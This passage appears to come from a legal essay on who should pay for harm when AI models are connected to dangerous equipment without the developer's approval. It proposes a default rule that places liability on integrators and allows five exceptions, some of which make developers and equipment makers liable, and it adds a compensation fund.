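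For chains of agents from several companies, Srinivasan offers lawmakers three options: joint liability, liability divided according to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. After an unsanctioned connection, that presumption would be unfair if the integrator had set up the coordinating agent in a way its developer prohibited. It would be better to presume that the integrator is responsible.

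### A proposed default rule

The following rule combines these arguments. No legislature has enacted it, and none of the writers discussed here proposes all of it.

By default, the integrator pays for harm that results from an unsanctioned connection. If the equipment can seriously injure people, the victim does not have to prove that the integrator was careless. A business that approved the connection and uses the system is liable alongside the integrator, and the two divide the cost between themselves. The developer is not liable merely because it could foresee that somebody would make such a connection. There are five exceptions and additions:

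1. A developer that advertised the use, demonstrated it or helped to build it cannot rely on a ban in its terms. Safety instructions do not count as advertising.
2. A developer is liable for its own carelessness if it knew of the dangerous connection, or received a specific warning that a reasonable company would have followed up. Monitoring that meets a published standard protects it from claims that it should have known, but not if it actually knew.
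3. A developer is liable for leaving out a central safeguard if the safeguard would have cost less than the harm it would prevent across all users, even after integrators had taken reasonable precautions.
4. The equipment's maker remains liable if its product lacked a cheap and obvious safety limit.
5. Businesses that connect models to dangerous equipment must carry insurance. A fund pays people injured by integrators who are unknown or uninsured, and can then claim the money back from anyone liable.

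Strict liability is easier to justify for the integrator than for the developer. Ramakrishnan's main objection to it is that a general-purpose model brings society large benefits that its developer cannot charge for. But a heating system mostly benefits the people who pay for it, so its price can include the cost of accidents.

Under this rule, the insured contractor and the building's owner would both be liable to the tenant, and the developer would pay only if it had encouraged the project, ignored a warning or left out a worthwhile safeguard. The fund would pay the passer-by, unless the developer had ignored complaints about the gate. The workshop's insurance would pay the visitor, or the fund would if the workshop had illegally failed to buy insurance. The company that released the weights would normally owe nothing, so the rule would not force it to stop releasing them.

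The fund is the weakest part, because people who follow the rules would pay for those who do not, and only a legislature could create it. Courts could apply much of the rest under existing negligence and product liability law. The third exception depends on technology that is still changing, so if developers learn to recognise dangerous connections cheaply and with few false alarms, they should bear a larger share of the losses they fail to prevent.
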